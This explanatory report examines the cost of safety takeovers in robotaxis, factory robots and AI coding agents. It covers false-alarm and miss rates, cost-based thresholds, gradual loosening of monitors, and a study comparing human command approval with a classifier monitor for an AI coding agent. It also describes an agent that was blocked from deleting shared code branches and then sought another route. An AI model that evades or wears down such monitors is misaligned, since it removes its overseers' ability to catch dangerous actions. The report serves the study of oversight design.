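# Measuring the operational cost of safety takeovers in deployed autonomous systems

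## What counts as a safety takeover, and what it costs

A safety takeover is any event in which a monitor, a safety system or a person stops an autonomous system or takes its task away. Self-driving cars, factory robots and software agents all have takeovers, because they all make mistakes that something or somebody else can sometimes catch in time. Every takeover has an operational cost, if only a few seconds of delay, so operators have a reason to want fewer. This cost is hard to measure, partly because each industry counts different events and names them differently.

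SAE's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for driving automation, describes a driverless taxi that stops because an object in its lane seems too big to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

In a factory, a laser scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm, and the arm halts when anyone steps inside a set boundary, even if they are only passing through. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) examines two such workstations in operating plants.

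A programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that runs commands by itself, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent searches the shared server for branches that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. A second model blocks the command because the programmer may have meant only the copies on one laptop. This case comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of how it screens its agent's actions.

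### Who starts a takeover, and what follows

The monitor is the person, fixed rule, or classifier that decides whether a takeover happens. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into allowed and not allowed. A monitor's threshold is the level of suspicion at which it acts. Loosening a monitor means making it act less often, and tightening it means making it act more often.

Sometimes the autonomous system monitors itself. A car at SAE's Level 3 drives itself under limited conditions while a person stays ready to take the wheel. When the car meets something it cannot handle, it issues an alert that SAE calls a request to intervene. In other cases a separate device or model intervenes, like the laser scanner or the second model above, or a person grabs the wheel or hits a red button. Factories have long distinguished between these cases. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the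 international standard for industrial robot cells, has separate headings for emergency stops (a person presses the button), protective stops (a safety device trips) and normal stops, which end a job and are not takeovers. Test drivers of self-driving cars use a broader term, disengagement, for any end of automated driving, whether the system or the driver caused it.

What happens next varies more. The simplest outcome is a stop. For vehicles, SAE calls this a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A remote person may instead help the vehicle, either by supplying information while it keeps driving itself (remote assistance) or by steering or braking it (remote driving). A person may also take over on site. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo sends roadside staff to a car that cannot continue, and they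 drive the passenger the rest of the way.

Language models add two outcomes with no close counterpart on the road. The provider can pass the request to a weaker model, and it can refuse the request altogether. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* has both. When the biology classifier on Claude Opus 5.5 fires, the less capable Opus 5 answers in its place, but the company blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. The safer substitute, whether a roadside stop, a human driver or a lesser model, is the fallback. (SAE uses that word more narrowly, for the response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions a system can handle.)

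One event can lead to several of these outcomes in turn. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), which the trucking company Aurora sent to US senator Edward Markey, a driverless truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request for help. In the coding case, the agent is told why its action was blocked and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Anthropic stops the agent and calls in the human.

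The definition leaves some borderline cases. A robot that slows as a worker approaches is still doing its task, so a slowdown is not a takeover, though it also reduces working time. Help requests are harder to classify. Waymo explained in its letter to Markey that its cars also ask for context when they could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Many such requests interrupt nothing, so counting them all overstates the number of takeovers. Counting only answered requests comes closer, but it would miss a car that stopped in a lane for half a minute and then resolved the problem itself.

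### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a takeover when nothing dangerous was happening. A miss is a dangerous case that the monitor lets through. Suppose a coding agent attempts 10,100 actions, of which 100 are dangerous (the counts are invented):

| | Monitor stops it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | 40 (false alarms) | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |

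The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases the monitor stops, here 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, here 20 in 100, or 20%. Users see 120 takeovers, a third of which are false alarms. If the agent becomes safer and dangerous actions become ten times rarer, the same monitor stops 8 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. Five in six takeovers are then false alarms, so the monitor looks worse even though neither rate has changed.

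False alarms are also easier to count than misses. A stop leaves a log entry, but nothing in the log marks a miss, so people discover one only if harm follows or they look for it. When Anthropic tested its coding monitor, it had 10,000 real actions for measuring false alarms but only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it.

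Somebody also has to label each case as safe or dangerous, and people can reasonably disagree about the label. The empty bag was harmless, so that stop was a false alarm, even though stopping was sensible given what the car could detect. Biology questions are harder to label. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. The company deliberately includes subjects such as virology in that scope because the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. When a vaccine researcher's harmless question goes to a weaker model, the researcher is worse off, but Anthropic's definition doesn't count this as a false positive. Two operators with identical monitors could therefore publish quite different false-alarm rates if they define false alarms differently.

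Bajrami and colleagues address a similar ambiguity on the factory floor. Their camera system labels each person near the robot as working with it or passing through, and they count the stops for each group separately. The scanner follows its rule correctly in both cases, but only the stops caused by people passing through might be avoidable with a better layout.

### The layers of cost

Staff time is the easiest cost to picture. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). A typical exchange lasts seconds, but the agents are paid even when no vehicle needs help. Dividing the payroll by the number of requests therefore gives a cost per request that rises as requests become rarer.

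Monitoring also uses computing power when no takeover occurs, because a monitor has to examine many actions to stop a few. Anthropic limits this in its coding agent by running a fast yes-or-no check first, and a slower reasoning step only on what the fast check flags. A takeover uses more computing power when a second model runs the request again. The provider's policy determines who pays for that, and users can be charged even for a false alarm. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges separately for the substitute model's answer. It also bills for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output appears, in the categories where it reports its lowest false-positive rates, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

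Factories have the clearest way of measuring delay. Bajrami and colleagues measure a protective stop by the cycle time lost to the stop, the restart and the reacceleration. They compare this with the loss from running the robot below its normal speed, because a count of stops alone would mislead: a plant could lose output by reducing its takeovers. Fewer people stray into a smaller protective zone, for example, but the robot must then brake harder or move more slowly all day. With language models, the delay can extend well beyond the request that caused it. OpenAI warns that if its systems identify many of an account's requests as potentially risky, extra checks may temporarily run on every request from that account to certain models, whatever the subject.

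A takeover can also reduce the quality of the work. After Claude automatically switches to a weaker model, that model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. One flag can therefore degrade an afternoon's output but appear in the log as a single event.

A stopped machine also gets in other people's way. A halted robot can leave the next station on its line without work. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, dark traffic signals caused a spike in confirmation requests from Waymo's cars. A backlog built up, and cars stopped in intersections and active lanes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, and argued that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry.

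Safety takeovers may also drive customers away. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its Fable 5 model, knowing this would frustrate legitimate biologists. A takeover log cannot show how many of them took their work elsewhere.

Finally, a takeover can create danger. A car standing in a live lane is a hazard, and remote advice can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

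Operators usually record the costs that show up in their own accounts or on their servers, such as stops, requests, shifts, computing and downtime, but they may not publish them. Waymo counts requests by city and time of day, but neither it nor the other six companies Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff step in. Headline figures can also leave out takeovers. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 159 seconds per motor for a soldering robot run on a live motor production line. That average excludes safety pauses and slowdowns, which are included only in a separate projection of output over a shift.

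Costs to other people mostly go unrecorded, such as the delay to drivers stuck behind the car, a fire crew's detour, or a user giving up. Reporting rules do not necessarily fix this. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment to United Nations rules on automated driving, points out that the text requires no report when a vehicle completes its safety stop in an unsafe place. Some takeovers are invisible even to the person affected. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company decided to make them visible and apologised. Until then, users received no notice that would have let them count these takeovers. Benefits are recorded even less, because a takeover that prevents an accident leaves no accident to record.

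### Per mile, per trip or per task

A count of takeovers means little without a denominator. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles and gives about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly ten miles per ride. If, for illustration, a car got stuck once every 10,000 miles, that would affect one ride in 1,000 and happen 400 times a week. A passenger cares about the rate per ride, while the city's fire department cares about the weekly total, which can keep growing with the fleet even if the rate per mile falls. Hours suit a factory robot, which covers no distance, and software takeovers can be counted per action, session or user.

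In its letter to Markey, May Mobility gave the lack of standard metrics as one reason for withholding its remote assistance rate, since the figures would not be comparable between companies. That is a fair objection to ranking companies by their rates, but a weaker reason for not publishing the rate alongside its definition.

An average over all users can hide a much higher rate of takeovers in one group. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. But if safeguards flagged one request in 1,000, and all the flagged requests came from security researchers who send 1% of requests, those researchers would lose one request in ten.

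Small false-alarm rates per action also add up over long tasks. The rate in the table is one in 250, the same rate Anthropic measured for its coding monitor. If false alarms are independent of one another, the chance that a task of *n* safe actions has none is (1 − 1/250)ⁿ. For 200 actions this is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 0.45, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. The average is 0.8 false alarms per task.

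That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent. They may not be, because a blocked agent often tries something similar next, and a project with unusual tools may trigger the same rule repeatedly. If false alarms always came in bursts of four, at the same overall rate, only about 18% of 200-action tasks would have any, but those tasks would typically be interrupted several times. Independent false alarms would trigger the three-blocks-in-a-row rule in only about one in 80,000 safe 200-action tasks, but correlated ones could trigger it far more often.

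The chance of a false alarm also depends on what counts as an action. File reads and edits inside the project skip Anthropic's classifier. If they make up 120 of the 200 actions, the rate of one in 250 applies only to the other 80, and the chance drops to 27%.

None of these figures yet includes the operational cost of a false alarm. In Anthropic's design, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so a 55% chance of at least one false alarm means that just over half of such tasks are slightly delayed. If every false alarm ended the session, those tasks would fail.

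## Where a threshold should sit, and why visible costs move it

A monitor rarely has enough evidence to be sure whether an action is dangerous. A classifier returns a score, or a camera picks up a shape that could be a bag or a rock, and somebody has to choose a threshold. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, describes how decision analysis can help with that choice. Signal detection theory, which underlies this approach, separates an observer's ability to tell danger from safety and their readiness to raise the alarm, which a raw error count mixes together.

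### The break-even point

Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let C_false be the cost of stopping a safe action, and C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous one through. Stopping the action costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and letting it run costs p × C_miss. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for classifiers in general. The simple form assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

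Suppose a false alarm costs $5 in delay and a miss costs $20,000 on average (invented figures, like all the dollar amounts here). The break-even probability of harm is 5/20,005, or about one in 4,000, because 4,000 false alarms at $5 cost as much as the one miss they prevent. So the monitor should stop an action even when it is 99.97% likely to be safe.

Many monitors produce a score rather than a probability, so it helps to restate the rule as a likelihood ratio: how many times more often this evidence turns up with dangerous actions than with safe ones. If a share r of all actions is dangerous, the monitor should act when

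likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − r) / r.

With danger in 1 of 10,000 actions, the right-hand side is (5/20,000) × 9,999, or about 2.5.

Cost and rarity enter this formula only in combination. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) make this point for classifiers, where the best decision rule stays the same when costs and frequencies change, as long as their combined ratio does not. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply it to a philosophical debate about how far values should set standards of proof, and conclude that nobody can set a threshold without knowing the base rate. A safety team likewise can't set one by considering only how bad a miss would be.

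Suppose the system has run for a while and nobody has seen any harm. A manager decides that $20,000 overstated the cost of a miss and lowers the estimate to $2,000. The required likelihood ratio rises tenfold, to about 25, just as it would if danger were ten times rarer.

How many extra misses this causes depends on the monitor. The table assumes that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe actions and one for dangerous ones. Their centres are three standard deviations apart, or four for the better monitor in the last row. Costs are per million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. They assume the original $20,000 per miss and are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

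| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor acting at a ratio of 2.5 | 3.6% | 12% | $180,000 | $230,000 | $410,000 |
| Same monitor at 25 | 0.5% | 33% | $25,000 | $670,000 | $695,000 |
| Better monitor at 2.5 | 1.3% | 3.8% | $65,000 | $75,000 | $140,000 |

The discount removes six in seven false alarms and nearly triples the misses. If the original estimate of harm was right, the total cost rises by about 70%. But in the manager's accounts, where each miss is priced at $2,000, the total would appear to fall from about $200,000 to $92,000.

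A clean record is some evidence for the discount, but usually not much. Suppose one miss in 100 costs $2 million and the other 99 cost nothing, which also averages $20,000 per miss. The chance of seeing no loss in 50 misses is then 60%. If losses were ten times rarer, that chance would be 95%, so 50 harmless misses favour the optimistic view by only 1.6 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 250 harmless misses. At the original threshold that means more than 20 million actions, and somebody would have to know that the misses had occurred.

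### Sliding along the curve or improving it

For any monitor, an engineer can try every possible threshold and plot the share of dangerous actions it stops against the share of safe actions it stops. The result is the monitor's trade-off curve, known as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The first two rows of the table are points on the same curve, so the one with fewer false alarms necessarily has more misses.

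The third row lies on a better curve, where both error rates are lower. A second sensor, more context about the user's request, or a slower check of doubtful cases might achieve this. These improvements cost money, but they don't have to increase the number of misses.

A reported 80% drop in false alarms could come from either change or a mixture of the two, because an operator can improve a monitor and then use the whole improvement to reduce false alarms. The better monitor could keep its miss rate at 12% and cut false alarms to 0.25%, a fourteenfold reduction from the first row. Users would welcome that, but it would cost about $245,000 per million actions, compared with $140,000 at the best threshold. An operator can therefore still set the threshold too loosely after a real improvement in the monitor.

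### Why false alarms get more attention

At the ratio of 2.5 and the threshold that minimises total cost, the monitor in the first row produces about 35,500 false alarms per million actions, catches 88 dangerous actions and misses 12. That is about 400 false alarms for every catch, so anybody who watches this monitor at work will correctly conclude that nearly all of its alarms are false.

Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions a week. If the team loosens the monitor's threshold to 25, false alarms drop from 355 to 50 in the first week, but misses rise from one every nine weeks to one every three. If one miss in 100 causes a serious loss, the expected time between serious losses falls from about 17 years to about 6. The person who made the change sees the benefit within a week but may have left the company long before a serious loss occurs.

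False alarms are also easier to attribute than losses. Each has a time, a user who may complain, and one obvious setting to blame. A loss usually has several causes, such as an ambiguous instruction or a missing backup, and people reviewing it may overlook a threshold that somebody changed two years earlier. This biases even careful managers toward loosening the threshold, because the feedback they get is mostly about false alarms.

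### Migration towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes a similar bias in whole organisations. He pictures work as a point moving within a space that has three edges. The organisation goes broke beyond the first edge, its staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Management pushes the point away from the first edge by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Because the way people work varies from day to day, they have many chances to learn which ways take less effort. The point is therefore likely to move steadily towards the accident edge.

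Backup protections can hide this migration, because weakening one layer of defence has no immediate visible effect while the others still work. One person's safety margin therefore depends on what people in other departments have already given up. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where decisions about berth design, passenger numbers, docking procedure and the captain's schedule each made sense on their own. A driverless car with both automatic braking and remote staff is open to the same problem, since each team can relax its own monitor by relying on the other's.

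Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, bring the picture closer to a testable claim by adding a margin, the line that an organisation treats as the limit of acceptable operation. During long quiet periods, people occasionally cross the margin without consequence, and it creeps outwards. After a painful and well-publicised accident, it jumps back inwards. For monitors, this implies a record of many small loosenings of the threshold, with an occasional abrupt tightening after bad news. Loosening should also be faster where false alarms are expensive.

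This account would be weaker if operators under steady cost pressure tightened their thresholds as often as they loosened them, if quiet years brought no loosening, or if operators with low-cost false alarms loosened as quickly as those with costly ones. Gradual loosening alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that had truly become safer would also have long quiet periods followed by justified loosening.

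Rasmussen's evidence is only suggestive. He relies heavily on reports of famous disasters, such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and nobody writes reports on organisations that migrated just as far without an accident. Cook and Rasmussen also concede that only accidents show unambiguously where the edge lies, which makes it easy to see migration in any accident afterwards. Monitors are a better test than most workplaces in this respect, because an engineer can read a threshold from a configuration file before anything goes wrong.

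### Normalization of deviance

Rasmussen's model explains less about what people believe while they are moving. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that question at NASA. For years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. Before Columbia broke apart in 2003, shuttles had a similar history of damage from insulating foam that came loose at launch. The original design allowed for neither the erosion nor the foam damage.

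Vaughan's *System Effects* traces how engineers and managers came to accept both problems, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. They examined each incident, concluded that the shuttle had withstood it, and flew again. The warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one without. Some were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Others became so routine that the machine seemed to be working as predicted.

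Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure before the Challenger disaster. She had expected misconduct because the presidential commission's report suggested "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. According to Times Higher Education, she found that the apparent rule violations complied with NASA's rules. In her account, production pressure still mattered, mainly because it made a thorough study of an ambiguous problem look like an unacceptable delay.

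The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger deviations. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster, and managers gave the event a lower official status than earlier foam losses from the same place. By 1985 engineers knew they needed data on how cold affected the O-ring seals, but the problem's low risk rating delayed the work that could have challenged that rating. On the eve of the Challenger launch they therefore lacked the test data to support their warning about the cold. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in question, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

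The same reasoning can loosen a launch review, even though it is not a classifier. In the earlier example, only one dangerous action in 100 would have caused a loss. Reviewers who judge each stop by whether harm would have followed will label 99 of every 100 correct stops as false alarms, then cite the high false-alarm rate as a reason to loosen the review.

Small steps make the change harder to notice. At each NASA review, reviewers judged damage against the last accepted level rather than the original specification. A team could move its monitor from a ratio of 2.5 to 25 in ten steps of 26% each. The first step raises the miss rate from 11.6% to 13.2%. On a test set of 52 dangerous actions, the number Anthropic had for its coding monitor, that adds less than one expected miss. Over all ten steps, expected misses on the same test set rise from 6 to 17, which anybody would notice if they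 compared the latest setting with the first.

If Vaughan is right, the records for a loosened monitor should show an orderly series of sincere approvals, each referring to the one before, and people should reclassify alarms as harmless before they change the threshold. Private messages showing that managers took a risk they thought unacceptable would count against her account in that case, as would reviews that regularly returned to the original standard and reversed earlier approvals. Her own history shows that NASA didn't normalize every problem. It grounded the shuttle for problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, and normalized those where the evidence was ambiguous and the shuttle still seemed to work.

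The two accounts also differ on the remedy. If cost pressure is the main reason the threshold loosens, reducing the cost of takeovers should slow the loosening. But if staff have also come to sincerely regard the old alarms as noise, reducing the cost may not bring the old threshold back.

### When the people who answer are busy

So far each false alarm has cost a fixed $5. That is a poor assumption when takeovers queue for a limited number of people. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, use standard queueing formulas to estimate how many remote staff a fleet of driverless vehicles would need. If C people can each finish μ requests an hour and λ requests arrive, then the average wait, among requests that wait at all, is

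1 / (Cμ − λ).

The denominator is spare capacity, so the wait grows very quickly as spare capacity runs out. Ten people who each take ten minutes per request, the service time that Hampshire and colleagues assume, can handle 60 requests an hour. At 50 requests an hour, about half have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is 3 minutes. At 58 an hour, which is 16% more, 88% have to wait and the average is 26 minutes, about nine times as long.

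Those eight extra requests an hour add about 1,390 minutes of waiting across the fleet, or nearly three hours per request. Most of that delay falls on other vehicles. C_false therefore depends on how busy the staff are, and a threshold that suits a quiet afternoon stops vehicles too often at rush hour. An operator can just as easily make the opposite mistake by loosening the monitor during a crisis, when each avoided request saves hours of waiting, and leaving it loose afterward. Once demand falls back to 50 requests an hour, avoiding one saves the whole fleet only about 27 minutes.

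Adding staff would also shorten the wait, without loosening the threshold. At 58 requests an hour, requests that have to wait would wait about 4 minutes with 12 people, rather than 30 minutes with 10. The fair comparison is between two more salaries and the extra misses from a looser threshold, but only the salaries appear in a budget.

Real requests also come in bursts, which increases the number of remote staff needed. The San Francisco power outage caused a large burst for Waymo, and Hampshire and colleagues give the smaller example of a fallen tree that stops one car and then the cars behind it. They estimate that New York would need 103 remote staff at peak times if requests arrive independently, and 122 if they are highly bursty. Both figures assume that driverless vehicles make up 10% of traffic and that each needs help once every 11,000 miles, the best rate any company had reported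 in California, so a less capable fleet would need more staff.

One request can also occupy several people. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analyse a proposed system in which a car nearing an uncertain situation sends many simulations of what might happen next to a group of remote workers, who respond to them in parallel. Larger batches of simulations cover more possibilities but need more workers at once. Daw and colleagues still find remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

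The delays caused by cutting staff can cancel the savings. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models trucks that need remote drivers, with three drivers for every ten trucks. Waiting and handovers already delayed deliveries at that ratio, and according to the study, a lower ratio would make the whole operation inefficient despite the smaller payroll.

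Cook and Rasmussen describe what happens when a hospital runs completely full. In one case, staff cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient, because somebody else's condition had worsened and the intensive care bed they were counting on would not come free. With no slack left, a small event in one ward affects what happens in another. Running full can also be profitable, since it spreads fixed costs over more patients, so managers have a reason to keep doing it. The records become less reliable too, because staff exaggerate how sick their patients are or claim that a free bed is still being cleaned. A takeover log from an overloaded support centre may deserve similar suspicion.

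### When loosening is right

Frequent alarms can make a system less safe. Where a person must respond, a monitor prevents harm only if that person takes the alarm seriously, and experiments on alarm fatigue address this concern. The monitor in the table flags 88% of dangerous actions at a ratio of 2.5 and 67% at 25. If reviewers, worn down by 400 false alarms per catch, properly examine only 60% of alarms at the tighter setting but 95% at the looser one, the tighter setting catches 53% of dangerous actions and the looser one 63%. In general, loosening from 2.5 to 25 catches more dangerous actions if it raises the share of alarms that get proper attention by more than a third.

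The argument is weaker for a monitor that blocks actions by itself, because it doesn't rely on a person staying attentive. But users may still switch off a monitor that annoys them, or approve every request without reading it. A needless stop can also be dangerous, for example by leaving a car in a live traffic lane, and if requests for help are queued, it delays help for someone in real trouble. These harms belong in C_false, and an operator who leaves them out will set the threshold too tight.

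Rasmussen offers some support for loosening the threshold. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because people under pressure will erode the margin in unpredictable ways. He advises making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. This advice is sound only if the operator has measured where the boundary is, which for a monitor means measuring its misses.

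That requirement distinguishes threshold drift from recalibration, which can look identical in a configuration file. Drift is gradual loosening without evidence that the added misses are acceptable, while recalibration is a change backed by measurement of both false alarms and misses. Moving from 2.5 to 25 is correct if better agents have made danger ten times rarer and somebody has checked. It is drift if the only new information is that users are complaining or that nothing has gone wrong lately.

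The direction of threshold changes over time is better evidence of whether an operator is drifting or recalibrating than whether an accident follows. Investigators looked closely at loosened safety triggers after the airliner crash on Guam in 1997 and the Uber test car's fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, but drift can continue for years without harm, and a well-measured recalibration can still precede a disaster. Estimates of cost and rarity can be wrong in either direction, so an operator who remeasures them should sometimes find that a monitor is too loose. A long run of changes that all loosen the threshold is possible without drift if the system keeps getting safer, but then the operator should have measurements of dangerous actions that show the improvement.

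## Controlled tests of human and automated monitors

Recalibration requires a measured miss rate, which is rarely available from ordinary operation. Researchers therefore plant dangerous cases among safe ones and count how many the monitor stops. The result depends heavily on which cases they plant, because a monitor that stops nearly all of one kind of danger may let most of another kind through.

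### Human approval against a classifier

A coding agent can ask its user to approve each command, or a classifier can decide instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

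The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
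| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Routine human approval would have been a poor backup to the classifier here. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

With this many testers, chance cannot explain the gap (the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is roughly 12% to 16%). The study's design leaves more room for doubt. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and a developer with a real database at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Using a made-up project also removes a human monitor's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant by their own request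 and which files belong to a colleague. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake.

A bigger gap is that Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either monitor in this experiment. A monitor that refused every command would have scored 100%. The classifier's false-alarm rate was measured on a different set of actions, and no rate is given for the testers, so readers can't compare how the two trade detection against false alarms.

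Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the post announcing the new default. In a blog post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that the classifier is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts in an hour, and is therefore more likely to have seen 50 of them when the dangerous one appears. Placing the command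 at a randomly chosen prompt number would have ruled this out, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when it appeared.

### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

Older experiments make fatigue or something like it more plausible, because they deliberately vary the conditions. Some test what happens when danger is rare, and others test what happens when alarms are often false. Anthropic's testers worked under both conditions.

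Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for targets in cluttered displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested whether such observers fail to see the target or see it but answer too fast. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten could not change their answers, and their miss rate rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates were 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra misses therefore seem to have been hasty key presses,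 which observers often recognized as mistakes a moment later.

A baggage screener who notices a mistake right after making it can run the belt backwards. But a user who approves the deletion of a database and regrets it half a second later can't stop it unless the system waits before running the command. Such a pause would delay every approved command, including safe ones.

Other remedies have done worse. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection. They also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from people reporting targets more readily rather than seeing them better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe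 trials*, from January 2026, still describes the effect as hard to reduce.

Experienced people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Fifty of these showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of all the images the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in one laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers there, compared with 30% in the clinic. Besides the higher frequency of cancer, the laboratory session differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that these differences should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory, yet they missed fewer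 cancers there.

By contrast, the radiologists' false positive rate fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be chance. A loosened threshold would produce fewer of both true and false alarms. If so, the radiologists loosened their thresholds without deciding to or leaving any record, and the only way to find a person's threshold is to test them.

An overall rate can also hide very rare kinds of danger. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of players looking for 78 illegal items in a baggage-screening game. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A user who has learned to double-check deletions may still approve an unusual change to access rights.

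Rarity explains only part of the result in Anthropic's study. People in the laboratory searches missed about 30% of rare targets, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The searchers knew exactly what to look for, and Fleck and Mitroff had warned theirs against answering automatically. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and were not told to watch for danger. They may also have failed to recognise some of the commands as dangerous, which paying closer attention would not have fixed.

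A permission prompt is also a kind of alarm, and nearly all such alarms are false. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) measured how false alarms affect the person responding to them in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that preceded their better-known 2007 paper. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures.

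After a correct alarm, students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure took 1.69 seconds to respond. Unaided students took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures, and students with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds after a correct alarm. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from normal readings.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means trusting it when it is silent. False alarms seemed to reduce both. Even in trials where no alarm sounded, the students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. A false alarm can therefore impair work long after it ends, and a log of interruptions would not record that effect.

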